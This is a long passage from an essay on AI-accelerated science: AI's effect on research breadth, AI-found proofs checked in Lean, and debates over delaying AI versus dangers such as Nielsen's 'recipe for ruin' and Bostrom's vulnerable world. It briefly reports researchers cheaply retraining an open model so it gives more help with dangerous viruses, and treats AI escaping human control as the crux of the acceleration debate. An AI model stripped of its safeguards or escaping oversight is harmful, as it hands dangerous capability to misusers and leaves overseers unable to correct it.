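AI may also be narrowing what scientists study. A January 2026 study in *Nature* covers 41.3 million papers across the natural sciences. Mint reports that scientists who used AI published more and were cited more, but that AI use reduced the range of topics by almost 5 percent and cut scientists' engagement with one another's work by 22 percent. James Evans, a co-author, describes this as closing off fields of research.

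The study compares research that used AI with research that did not, so part of the difference could come from the kinds of scientists and subjects that adopted AI first. It also came out before the agents that Schwartz and Karch use, and the papers it examined mostly used older kinds of AI that need a lot of data. Such tools draw people towards subjects where data is plentiful, which do not include dark matter or quantum gravity.

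Mint also describes a Google survey of more than 600 scientists. Almost half said AI pushes them towards safer projects that are sure to produce a paper quickly, and only 28 percent said it helps them do more speculative work. Smolin and Hossenfelder had already complained that physicists avoid risky projects. So far AI seems to have made safe projects easier without making universities or funders keener on risky ones.

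### What AI has done in mathematics

AI has achieved much more in mathematics than in physics, partly because mathematicians can check a proof without an experiment. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), the model used methods from algebraic number theory that specialists in the problem rarely tried. The burden of knowledge makes it hard for people to find such connections between specialities, so it is encouraging that AI found one.

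Many of the later proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical arguments. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the ones before it. As Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the rest. People still have to confirm that the theorem stated in Lean is the one they wanted proved.

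Three sets of claims from the autumn of 2026 have reached different stages of checking.

In early September OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow, and the problem is whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth. In OpenAI's proof, a smooth flow breaks down after a finite time. Mint reports that an internal model found the proof in 88 hours, and that one expert thought the 166-page paper far from clear. OpenAI also released a formal proof, and Chandra and colleagues treat the problem as solved, but no outside group appears to have published a certification of the proof.

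The official problem allows an outside force to push on the fluid. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed that a flow can break down even without one. Their proof comes with about 600,000 lines of Lean, but *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) says that nobody has checked it independently and that its numerical part is not yet public. Even if both proofs are right, real water will not reach infinite speed, because the equations treat a fluid as perfectly continuous and water consists of molecules.

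On 6 October OpenAI published hundreds of manuscripts by the same internal model. Mint counts 719, with solutions to at least 372 open problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives 722. Many include Lean proofs, which anyone can run. OpenAI accepts that the others could contain errors, and mathematicians will need a long time to read them. A few researchers have already built on some of the results.

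The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has been checked the most thoroughly. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, and many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their subject. Alpöge announced on 20 November that he and Claude had proved it, and released a proof in 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

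They based this on four checks. Experts had already examined the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem he had proved exactly matched that statement. Several independent programs checked the proof, including two that their designers had proved cannot accept an invalid proof.

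The Lean and Mathlib communities certified only the original hypothesis, not the more general version that Alpöge also claims to have proved. The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award its prize, according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* Its rules require publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the delay is no sign that the proof is wrong. The hypothesis is now a theorem by any ordinary standard, though the Oxford mathematician James Maynard notes that nobody fully understands the proof yet.

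Physicists could use Lean to confirm that a prediction follows from a theory, and a machine that can prove the Riemann hypothesis might also settle hard mathematical questions about quantum gravity. But Woit thinks such checking is mostly irrelevant to fundamental physics. He is largely right about the stall, because physicists cannot use Lean to find out whether a theory of dark matter is true.

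## What would be lost by waiting longer for the answers?

AI might still bring physicists new laws decades before they would find them on their own. If people waited, they would go longer without knowing how the universe works, and without any technology the new laws made possible. If slower AI also meant slower medicine, some people would die who could have lived. Some writers also think a civilization that stops advancing is in danger for that reason alone.

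### Knowledge for its own sake

The laws of nature will be the same in 2060 as in 2040, but waiting could in principle destroy the evidence for them. *The Return of a Static Universe and the End of Cosmology* (Krauss and Scherrer, 2007) describes what astronomers would see in the very distant future if dark energy is a cosmological constant. The Milky Way, Andromeda and their small neighbours would merge into one galaxy. Within about 100 billion years, the expansion of the universe would carry all other galaxies beyond the horizon, and their last light would then fade until nobody could detect it.

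The cosmic microwave background will fade too. After 100 billion years its typical wavelength will be about a metre, and its intensity will have fallen by a factor of about a trillion. Later, the thin gas between the stars will block it completely. Stars will also have made so much helium that astronomers could hardly tell how much came from the Big Bang. Even if they knew general relativity, they might conclude that they live in a single island of stars in an empty, unchanging universe, which was the standard view around 1900.

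The time left before this deadline is about seven times the present age of the universe. A twenty-year delay would use up one five-billionth of it. If dark energy is now weakening, as DESI's results hint, the evidence might last even longer.

Some evidence is available only briefly. In 1987 detectors caught about two dozen neutrinos from a star that exploded in a small neighbouring galaxy, and physicists have waited for a closer explosion ever since. Missing the next one could set them back by decades. But they can avoid that by keeping their detectors running, with or without better AI.

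The laws of physics can still be discovered later, but some of the people who want to know them will die first. The Belgian physicist Robert Brout co-wrote one of the first papers on the Higgs field in 1964 and died in 2011, a year before CERN found the particle. Peter Higgs, then 83, attended the announcement. About 60 million people die every year, so during a twenty-year delay more than a billion people would die without learning what dark matter is. Most of them would never have wondered about it, so the loss would fall on those who had. It would also be limited in time, because everyone born after 2060 would have the answer on either timetable.

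### Would an answer that nobody understands count?

Someone who wonders what dark matter is wants to understand it, and an AI's answer might not help them do that. Mathematicians are already arguing about a similar problem. On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published a statement, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Their main claim, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026), is that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding and insight.

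The medallists think famous problems are useful because of what people learn from them. According to the full text in Digi24's *Cei mai mari 25 de matematicieni ai lumii avertizează asupra amenințării AI*, a solution used to be a clear sign that somebody had found a new idea, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified for years. An AI company that uses the same problem to test its model may produce the solution without teaching anyone the idea behind it.

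By October, 28 medallists and more than 8,000 other researchers had endorsed the statement, according to Mint. Terence Tao, one of the first to sign, had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI only a few months earlier, as Howlett (2026) reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline*. In a comment quoted on Simon Willison's blog (2026), Tao compares good open problems to a non-renewable resource that people are mining. He also fears that mathematicians will stop sharing promising ideas, because a mere rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it first. If Tao is right, going faster would also mean losing some knowledge.

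Mathematicians have an obvious interest in protecting their profession, but their argument predates the threat from AI. Collas (2026) recalls in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* that William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982, thought the right question was how mathematicians advance human understanding rather than how they prove theorems.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, expects the medallists' objections to become less convincing over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that what counts as understanding changes. For example, the classification of finite simple groups spans thousands of pages by many authors, more than any one person can fully absorb. Mathematicians accept it anyway, and Nguyen thinks they could collectively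 interpret an AI's work in the same way.

Physics may be easier in this respect, because a law can be much simpler than the work that led to it. If an AI predicted that dark matter was a particle with a certain mass, and a detector then found that particle, people would know what dark matter was even if nobody could follow the AI's reasoning. A theory of quantum gravity could be much harder to grasp, but physicists are used to partial understanding, since they have used quantum mechanics for a century while disagreeing about what it means.

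The computer scientist Hector Zenil suggested to Mint that scientists might become like archaeologists, trying to work out how AI made its discoveries. They could still come to understand those discoveries, but the delay would reduce the benefit of speed. If AI found a theory in 2040 that physicists would otherwise have found in 2060, and physicists then needed fifteen years to make sense of it, anyone who wanted to understand the theory would gain only five years instead of twenty.

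### What engineers could do with new laws

Frank Wilczek, who shared a Nobel Prize for finding the equations of the strong force, doubts that new fundamental laws would have much practical use. Quantum physics and relativity made transistors, lasers, GPS and nuclear power possible, but he argues in the 2019 MIT Physics essay *Have We Come to the End of Physics?* that the known laws already seem more than adequate for engineering, chemistry and biology. Physicists knew all the principles behind today's technology by the 1950s.

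A rough estimate supports him. If new particles become important only above some energy Λ, their effect on processes at a much lower energy E is usually no larger than about

(E/Λ)².

Chemical reactions involve a few electronvolts, and the LHC has searched for many kinds of new particle up to about a trillion electronvolts. Anything heavier would change chemistry by around one part in 10²³, far too little for an engineer to notice. This argument doesn't cover very light particles such as axions, but they would interact with ordinary matter so weakly that nobody has yet detected one.

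Engineers have also found little use for most of the particles that physicists already know. The top quark and the Higgs boson, for example, decay almost instantly. Muons are a partial exception, because they pass through rock and cosmic rays produce them naturally. In 2017 a team used them to find a large hidden space in the Great Pyramid.

People have been badly wrong before about which discoveries would be useful. Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, said in 1933 that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". Chemists discovered fission five years later, which led to the atomic bomb by 1945 and the first nuclear power plant in 1954, according to Dubach's *The Physics Department That Slowed Down*. Mint notes that 16th-century mathematicians considered imaginary numbers useless, but electrical engineers and quantum physicists now depend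 on them.

Still, Rutherford's mistake is only weak evidence against Wilczek. In 1933 physicists had no good theory of the nucleus, which is part of all ordinary matter. They now have a well-tested theory of ordinary matter, so a comparable surprise would probably have to involve something that barely affects such matter.

Even when a law turns out to be useful, finding it later may not delay engineers. Because of relativity, clocks on GPS satellites run about 38 microseconds a day faster than clocks on the ground. Without a correction, errors in position would grow by roughly ten kilometres a day. The United States launched the first GPS satellite in 1978, 63 years after Einstein presented general relativity. If he had not found the theory until 1935, engineers would still have had it in plenty of time. A later discovery of fission, by contrast, would have delayed its applications.

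Physics research also produces useful by-products, such as the World Wide Web, which Tim Berners-Lee invented at CERN in 1989 to help physicists share information. But these come from doing the research, so an AI that only supplied the answers might not produce them.

Popular versions of the case for acceleration promise much more than this. Dubach quotes the comedian Jimmy Carr, who said that pointing AI at physics might bring "a world of plenty". Cheap fusion power would help create one, but it doesn't require a new law of physics. Physicists worked out in the 1930s how fusion powers the sun, but they still lack a reactor that produces electricity at a reasonable price. Dubach reports that DeepMind has trained an AI system to control the hot plasma in an experimental reactor in Switzerland. The practical gains from AI in physics will probably come mostly from this kind of work.

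### Lives

The greatest loss from delay would be in medicine and has almost nothing to do with fundamental physics. Kuruc and Manley write that ageing causes most of the world's deaths and chronic disease, even in the poorest regions. They argue that slowing it would be enormously valuable on a wide range of ethical views, because the same number of people would live longer and healthier lives. If AI could deliver such treatments, people would die in each year of waiting whom the treatments could have saved.

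The losses from waiting are central to Matthew Barnett's case for acceleration. Barnett co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. In a 2026 discussion on the forum LessWrong, he said he would fight regulations that delay medical progress and so cause billions of deaths. When someone objected that patients cannot sue over undiscovered cures, he replied that what matters is whether their deaths are a harm worth preventing, regardless of who is legally liable.

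Barnett is right about that, but reaching "billions" would take a long delay as well as very good medicine. At about 60 million deaths a year, the total passes two billion only after more than thirty years. To count all of those deaths, we also have to assume that AI would have prevented every one, starting immediately. But doctors would need years to test a treatment for ageing, and some people would die of other causes. If we assume more cautiously that AI would prevent a quarter of deaths, the loss over twenty years is about 300 million lives, which is still terrible.

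Barnett also acknowledges that his case "depends in large part on the risk being low". His opponents think the risk is very high. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares say it would be a tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence, and Yudkowsky recalls spending several years trying to build it as fast as possible. But they call "now or never" a false dichotomy and argue that people can have the benefits later if they first take the time to learn how to build superintelligence safely.

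Yudkowsky and Soares suggest other sources of hope for sick and elderly people. Researchers can continue to develop gene therapies and cancer vaccines without superintelligence, and they can use AI systems that do only one kind of task. Dubach reports that at least 75 drugs that AI helped to discover have already entered clinical trials, up from three in 2016, and that 80 to 90 percent of them have passed the first phase. That phase mainly tests whether a drug is safe, so the pass rate is weak evidence of how many will work.

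The other suggestion is to preserve the brains of people who die, in the hope that future doctors can revive them. Yudkowsky and Soares think this gives a dying person better odds than a rushed superintelligence would. Nobody has revived a person preserved this way, so the comparison depends almost entirely on their view that a rushed superintelligence would kill everyone.

Humanity does not have to choose between "now or never", but someone who is 80 may face something close to that choice. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that an AI that kills everyone would kill that person too. They also object that nobody has asked sick people whether they want to put their families in danger for a chance of a cure. Barnett would deny that the danger is so great. So the two sides disagree mostly about whether AI systems would escape human control, and much less about the value of saving lives.

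### The danger of standing still

Thiel's argument about stagnation is mostly about politics. Dubach reports that in 2025 Thiel told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* that progress had not stopped: "the velocity had slowed, it wasn't zero". Dubach's figures for American productivity, meaning output adjusted for labour and capital, fit that description. Productivity grew by about 1.7 percent a year from 1947 to 1973, but has grown by only about 0.4 percent a year since 2004.

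In an October 2024 interview with the Hoover Institution, Thiel accepted that new technologies are dangerous but said it is "even more dangerous not to do them". If an economy stops growing, he argues, people can become richer only at one another's expense, so politics turns nasty and governments become more authoritarian. He told The Spectator, in *‘I’ve been allergic to AI for a long time’* (2025), that fear of nuclear weapons helped to cause the slowdown, because people responded by trying to restrain science. He dislikes much about AI, but he thinks people would be mad to refuse it if nothing else can provide growth.

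*EA as Antichrist*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reconstructs his reasoning. Stagnation leads to conflict over limited resources, and AI appears to be the only source of technological growth in the near future, so people should accept somewhat more risk from new technology in exchange for growth.

Japan is some evidence against the first of these steps. Its economy has grown by less than 1 percent a year on average since the early 1990s, and it is still a peaceful democracy. This suggests that societies can cope with stagnation for quite a long time, though it does not refute Thiel, because Japan's economy still grew and Japan could trade with countries that were growing faster. Thiel also told The Spectator that AI may replace workers and that its profits may go to a few big companies, so many people will feel that others are gaining at their expense. Growth of that kind might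 cause some of the conflict he hopes growth will prevent.

The philosopher William MacAskill worries more about weapons. His book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) has a chapter on technological stagnation, which terrifies him, according to The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism*. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) explains that he expects stagnation because new ideas are getting harder to find and because birth rates fall as countries become richer. Progress might then stop when people can already make terrible weapons but cannot yet defend themselves against them. MacAskill compares humanity to someone climbing a cliff without ropes, who will eventually tire and fall if they stay where they are.

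Nuclear war and engineered diseases are state risks, which accumulate for as long as the world stays in a given condition. Building superintelligence is a transition risk, which comes from making a change, however long the world then stays there. If the chance of a catastrophe is r in each year, the chance of avoiding one for n years is

(1 − r)ⁿ.

Suppose r, the annual chance of a catastrophe, is one in a thousand. The chance of a catastrophe is then about 2 percent over twenty years, 10 percent over a century and 63 percent over a thousand years. A permanent stall would almost certainly end in catastrophe, but a delay of a couple of decades would add far less risk.

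The formula also assumes that the yearly risk never changes. But governments have reduced the number of nuclear warheads from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000 without any new physics. New technology can also raise the risk, since nobody in 1950 could have engineered a virus. MacAskill's argument is therefore strongest for particular technologies, such as faster vaccines and better ways to detect a new disease, rather than for discoveries such as what dark matter is, which would not protect anyone from an epidemic.

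Some longtermists, who believe that improving the distant future should be a moral priority, argue that never building advanced AI would be nearly as bad as extinction. They fear that people would stay on Earth for perhaps another 100,000 years, living much as they do now, until an asteroid or a supervolcano killed them. Humanity would then have achieved only a tiny fraction of what it could have by settling other stars.

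This is an argument against giving up on AI for good, but most people who want to slow it down hope to build it later. It counts against a pause only if the pause might become permanent. Thiel gives a reason to think it might. He told the Hoover Institution that to stop anyone from building AI, a government would have to monitor "every keystroke everywhere". A government that powerful might never give up control. Supporters of a long pause need to explain how it would end, though they could reply that advanced AI depends on large data centres, which are much easier to watch than keystrokes.

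### Astronomical waste

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, made perhaps the most extreme estimate of what delay could cost. He imagines that people will one day settle the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. Until they do, its stars shine without supporting anyone. His estimate of the loss uses three rough numbers:

- The supercluster contains about 10¹³ stars.
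- With very advanced technology, people could use each star to run about 10⁴² computer operations a second.
- A human brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations a second, or fewer.

The stars could therefore support about

10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

simulated people at a time. If each of them lived for a century, every century of delay would cost 10³⁸ lives. That is about 3 × 10²⁸ lives a second, which Bostrom rounds up to 10²⁹. He also gives a figure for readers who doubt that a simulation could be a person. With ten billion biological humans around each star, every second of delay would still cost more than ten trillion lives.

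Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, even though these numbers seem to favor speed overwhelmingly. Galaxies last for billions of years. If the stars can support people for one billion years, a delay of ten million years loses 1 percent of the total, which is also the average loss from raising the risk of extinction by one percentage point. By the same reasoning, a twenty-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers that risk by more than one in 50 million.

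*Astronomical waste*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the phrase in his title strictly means the loss from delay, but that people usually apply it to extinction, which he thought was the greater loss.

This calculation hardly depends on new physics, because Bostrom chose technologies that engineers had already outlined using known laws. But it does assume that something is lost when a possible life never begins. Bostrom also considers a person-affecting view, on which people's duties are mainly to those who exist now or will exist anyway. Someone who holds that view has to weigh the risk of dying in a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age before the new medicine arrives, and so has a much stronger reason to hurry. This is why Bostrom could put safety first in 2003 but recommend moving quickly in 2026, when he counted only people now alive.

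*The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions*, another essay on the same forum, questions whether the argument for safety carries over so easily to AI. Supporters of delay treat the years of life it would take from people today as negligible beside the loss of all future generations. That reasoning fits a giant asteroid, which would leave nobody behind, but an AI that replaced humanity might build a civilization of its own. A utilitarian who counts every happy mind equally cannot assume that such a civilization would be worthless. Nobody knows whether its members would be happy, or conscious, and most people who fear extinction would not be consoled even if its members were both.

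## How could new scientific knowledge endanger humanity?

Humanity may be better off making some discoveries late or never, though waiting does harm too. A discovery can be dangerous even if AI always does what its users ask, because one user may want to use it for a vaccine and another for a weapon. Whether people could lose control of AI is a separate question, so we assume for now that they keep it.

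### Nielsen's argument

Michael Nielsen co-wrote the best-known complaint that science is slowing down, the 2018 survey of Nobel-winning discoveries. Seven years later Nielsen argued that speeding science up could be a disaster. His reasoning has four steps:

1. Deep understanding of nature gives people power to do both good and harm. Quantum mechanics led to computer chips and much of modern medicine, but also to nuclear weapons.
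2. Some of the harmful power may be cheap and easy to use. Nielsen calls a simple, inexpensive technology that could end humanity a "recipe for ruin". Nobody knows of one today.
3. Superintelligence would speed up science, so people would find any such recipes sooner. It would also help people with little training to use them.
4. Safeguards in AI systems would not prevent this for long, because somebody would build a system without them.

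The fourth step is about alignment, the work of making AI do what its users and society want. AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but Nielsen expects demand for models that don't refuse, both from armies and from idealists who dislike any limit on the truth. He cites a team led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, which needed only a few hundred dollars to retrain a freely available model to give much more help with dangerous viruses. Nielsen accepts elsewhere that the people who tested this model could have found the same information in other ways, though perhaps more slowly.

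Nielsen also thinks alignment work speeds up the race. Training with human feedback made ChatGPT polite enough to become hugely popular, and its success drew enormous sums into AI. He fears that many people who work on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction, or something similarly bad, more likely, though he hopes he is "totally wrong".

Safeguards may still delay the danger. As long as only a few companies can afford to run the best models, they can watch for dangerous requests and block them. Nielsen replies that each level of ability soon becomes cheap. GPT-3 was huge and costly in 2020, and within four years many freely available models were far better.

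The second step is the hardest to establish. Nielsen uses fire, which anyone can start for free, to show that a tiny effort can do vast damage. In 2014 the United States spent about $273 billion on fire protection and still lost $55 billion to fire. But a fire stops when it runs out of fuel, while the damage from a recipe for ruin would have to reach almost everyone on Earth.

Nielsen admits that he cannot prove such a recipe exists. Any recipe that people can already describe doesn't take superintelligence to find, and a responsible person would not publish it anyway. He has noticed that physicists and chemists often find the idea plausible while economists do not, and he thinks this is because physicists and chemists have a better sense of how much power is hidden in matter. That may explain the disagreement without showing who is right.

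The leaders of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to bring about the apocalypse they had predicted. The cult had more than 10,000 members by the mid-1990s, including trained scientists. Its nerve gas attacks killed more than twenty people and injured thousands. Aum shows that some people do want to end the world, which others doubt, but also that a rich and determined group could fall far short of that aim. Nielsen worries that AI would supply the competence such groups have lacked.

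### How he changed his mind

In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) describes a "personal crisis" that began in the second half of the 2010s. He had spent several years working on AI and written a popular book about neural networks. As his doubts grew, he considered changing careers, becoming an activist against AI, or taking the book offline. He had believed for most of his life that speeding up science was wise, but now wonders whether that belief was "in fact, foolish".

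This position is compatible with his earlier complaint, since science can be slowing down and still be dangerous to speed up. His doubts began around the time he was writing with Collison. He also says he would probably leave the problem to future generations if superintelligence were not coming.

Nielsen proposes "coceleration", which means speeding up safety along with technology. Companies already provide the kinds of safety that customers notice. Airlines lose business when their planes crash, for example, so flying has become extremely safe. But companies have much less reason to prevent harm that appears slowly or falls on strangers, such as the damage that refrigerator chemicals did to the ozone layer. Nielsen wants more people to work on this neglected kind of safety, mostly outside the AI companies, by strengthening laws, institutions and defences.

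One of Nielsen's suggestions is a tax on dangerous AI, similar to a carbon tax. The rate would be very hard to set. Recent American governments have put the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide at less than $10 to more than $200, and the harm from an AI system that has not yet revealed anything dangerous is much harder to estimate. Nielsen also supports a pause or slowdown, but when he asks himself what people should do instead of alignment, his first answer is "I wish I knew."

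### The urn of inventions

Nielsen's recipe for ruin is a more extreme version of an older idea. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Humanity has drawn many balls but no black one, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care.

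To show what a black ball might be like, he imagines that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction that these bombs use, in which each atom that splits causes others to split. But a real bomb also needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce.

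Szilard would have wanted to keep this secret, but he could hardly persuade other physicists to stop their research without telling them why. If the American government had closed every physics department, the dismissed physicists would have wondered why, and some would have worked out the secret. Scientists in other countries would have found it too. Once people began blowing up cities, governments might have tried to confiscate all glass and batteries, with constant searches and harsh punishments. Bostrom calls this the optimistic version, and in the other version society collapses.

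A weapon becomes more dangerous as more people are able to use it, because small risks add up across people just as they do across years. Suppose each person with the weapon has a one in a million chance of destroying a city in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so is about one in 100,000 if ten people have the weapon, but 63 percent if a million people do, even though nobody has become more violent.

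Bostrom hypothesizes that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments cannot reliably stop individuals from secretly doing something terrible, no authority can make countries cooperate when their vital interests are at stake, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

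He describes four ways in which a technology could be this dangerous:

- Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction, as with easy nuclear weapons.
- Powerful countries have a strong reason to strike first, for example because whoever does so can destroy the other side's weapons.
- Millions of people each gain from doing something slightly harmful, and the total harm is devastating, as it would be if global warming were far more severe.
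- A technology has a hidden danger, so the first people to use it cause a disaster by accident.

"Devastation" here means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. That would be far worse than any war in history, but humanity could recover from it, so the hypothesis could be true without any existential risk in the strict sense. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody should be confident it is false.

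### Policing the world

Bostrom says the world would need far stronger policing and global government to protect itself from every possible black ball. Stopping individuals would take "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". In one scenario, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and officials respond when software detects something suspicious. For particular dangers, he suggests milder measures, such as requiring background checks in some laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA for everyone else.

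*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that the urn contains such a technology, but in a comment on the essay, its author rejects Bostrom's policy as unhelpful. One reason for doubt is that surveillance would have to work every time, including on the people who run it, some of whom might want to use the weapon themselves.

A worldwide surveillance state could also become the kind of permanent loss it was supposed to prevent. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse point out that a global government would have no rivals and could use AI to entrench itself, so its constitution might last an extremely long time. If that government were cruel, its people would have no outside help.

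Bostrom can reply that even people who distrust surveillance would choose it over the repeated destruction of whole regions, and they probably would if they knew that was the choice. But he says that in some cases the surveillance system would have to exist before the dangerous technology does, so people would have to give up their privacy before anyone had demonstrated the danger. His milder measures are easier to defend because people would lose little by adopting them if the danger turned out not to exist.

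In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) looks for a way to have surveillance without tyranny. Inspections and monitoring already help prevent fires, plane crashes and the spread of nuclear weapons, but whoever does the watching gains power. He hopes cryptography can limit this power. For example, a company might check a DNA order against a list of dangerous sequences without learning what the customer is making. He accepts that nobody yet knows how to build a whole system of this kind.

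### Fission, Castle Bravo and mirror life

The history of nuclear weapons shows how hard it is to hold back a discovery. Szilard assigned his patent on the chain reaction to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in Berlin that uranium atoms could split. Early the next year, Szilard asked other physicists to stop publishing research on chain reactions, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published measurements suggesting that a chain reaction was possible.

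American physicists later stopped publishing on fission, but this also gave away their work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that articles on fission had disappeared from foreign journals and guessed that the Americans were building a bomb. The United States tested one in July 1945, six years and seven months after Hahn and Strassmann's discovery, and the Soviet Union followed in 1949.

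Szilard foresaw the danger of nuclear weapons years in advance and knew nearly everyone he had to persuade, but he still failed. The difficulty of making fissile material has limited the spread of these weapons more than anything else and, with the help of treaties, has kept the number of nuclear-armed countries to nine. A weapon that needed no rare material could spread without this limit.

The Castle Bravo test shows that experts can also misjudge a danger in their own field. In March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a blast of about 6 megatons, but it reached 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing. The extra 9 megatons equalled about 600 Hiroshima bombs. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, whose radio operator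 died that September.

A few years earlier, physicists had checked whether a hydrogen bomb could set fire to the nitrogen in the air and kill almost everything on Earth, and concluded that it could not. Nielsen is glad that the mistake was in the lithium calculation and not in this one. The mistake shows that a group of outstanding scientists can overlook something important when the stakes are very high. It doesn't mean that the atmosphere was ever close to catching fire, because the two calculations were not equally difficult.

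Mirror life is a more hopeful case. Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life uses almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Some scientists think the immune systems of people, animals and plants would largely fail to recognize it, so it could spread unchecked and wipe out many species.

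Nobody can make a mirror organism yet. In December 2024 Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in *Science* against creating one unless new evidence showed it to be safe. Some of them had been working towards mirror life and gave up that work. They thought building it would take at least another decade, so governments and funders had time to act.

Research on mirror organisms was unusually easy to stop, however, because few laboratories were involved, no industry depended on the work, and chemists can make useful mirror molecules without making a mirror organism. Virus research is harder to restrain because doctors already use modified viruses to treat genetic diseases and cancer. Researchers who want to improve those treatments have to learn how viruses enter cells and avoid the immune system, which someone designing a weapon would also want to know.

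### Could a physics experiment destroy the Earth?

Bostrom's fourth kind of danger, the accidental disaster, has long been a concern in fundamental physics. One such disaster would be vacuum decay. Empty space might not be in its lowest possible energy state. If it isn't, a violent enough particle collision could in theory tip a tiny region into a lower state. The change would spread at almost the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

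Piet Hut and Martin Rees asked in *How Stable Is Our Vacuum?* (1983) whether a particle accelerator could destroy the vacuum. They answered that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been colliding for billions of years at energies far beyond those of any accelerator. The most energetic ones that strike the Earth's atmosphere produce collisions with more than thirty times the energy of those at the Large Hadron Collider. If such collisions could destroy the vacuum, they would have done so long ago.

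People have also worried that colliders might create tiny black holes or strangelets, which are hypothetical lumps of quarks that might convert ordinary matter into more strangelets. CERN's 2008 safety review estimated that cosmic rays hitting the Earth had already produced the equivalent of all the collisions in the LHC's entire research programme about 100,000 times over.

This argument has a gap, because whatever a cosmic ray creates when it hits the Earth keeps moving very fast and might pass straight through. A collider could create something slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano addressed this in 2008 by studying white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are so dense that they would stop even a fast black hole. The black hole would then destroy the star, but these stars have survived billions of years of cosmic rays.

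In *Is a Doomsday Catastrophe Likely?* (2005), Max Tegmark and Bostrom raised a different problem, that our survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. People can only observe a part of the universe that hasn't been destroyed, so they would find that theirs had survived even if vacuum decay were common.

They avoided the problem by using the age of the Earth. Suppose that vacuum decay reached any given place once every 100 million years on average. The chance of lasting t million years would then be

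e^(−t/100).

If natural catastrophes such as vacuum decay destroyed a planet every 100 million years on average, a planet whose inhabitants appeared a billion years before us would have been e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely to survive until they did. Nearly all observers would then live on planets that formed early. But the Earth formed about nine billion years after the Big Bang, when many similar planets were already billions of years old. From this, Tegmark and Bostrom calculated with 99.9 percent confidence that such catastrophes happen less than once in a billion years. Accelerators add only a tiny fraction to the number of high-energy collisions in the universe, so the risk that they cause vacuum decay must be far smaller than the natural risk.

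In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg object that any safety argument may itself contain a mistake. The true risk is

P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed),

where "sound" and "flawed" refer to the argument. Suppose that an argument puts the risk at one in a trillion, but has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If the risk would be one in a million given a flaw, the overall risk is about one in a billion, a thousand times the stated figure. With about eight billion people alive, that is an average loss of eight lives, before counting future generations.

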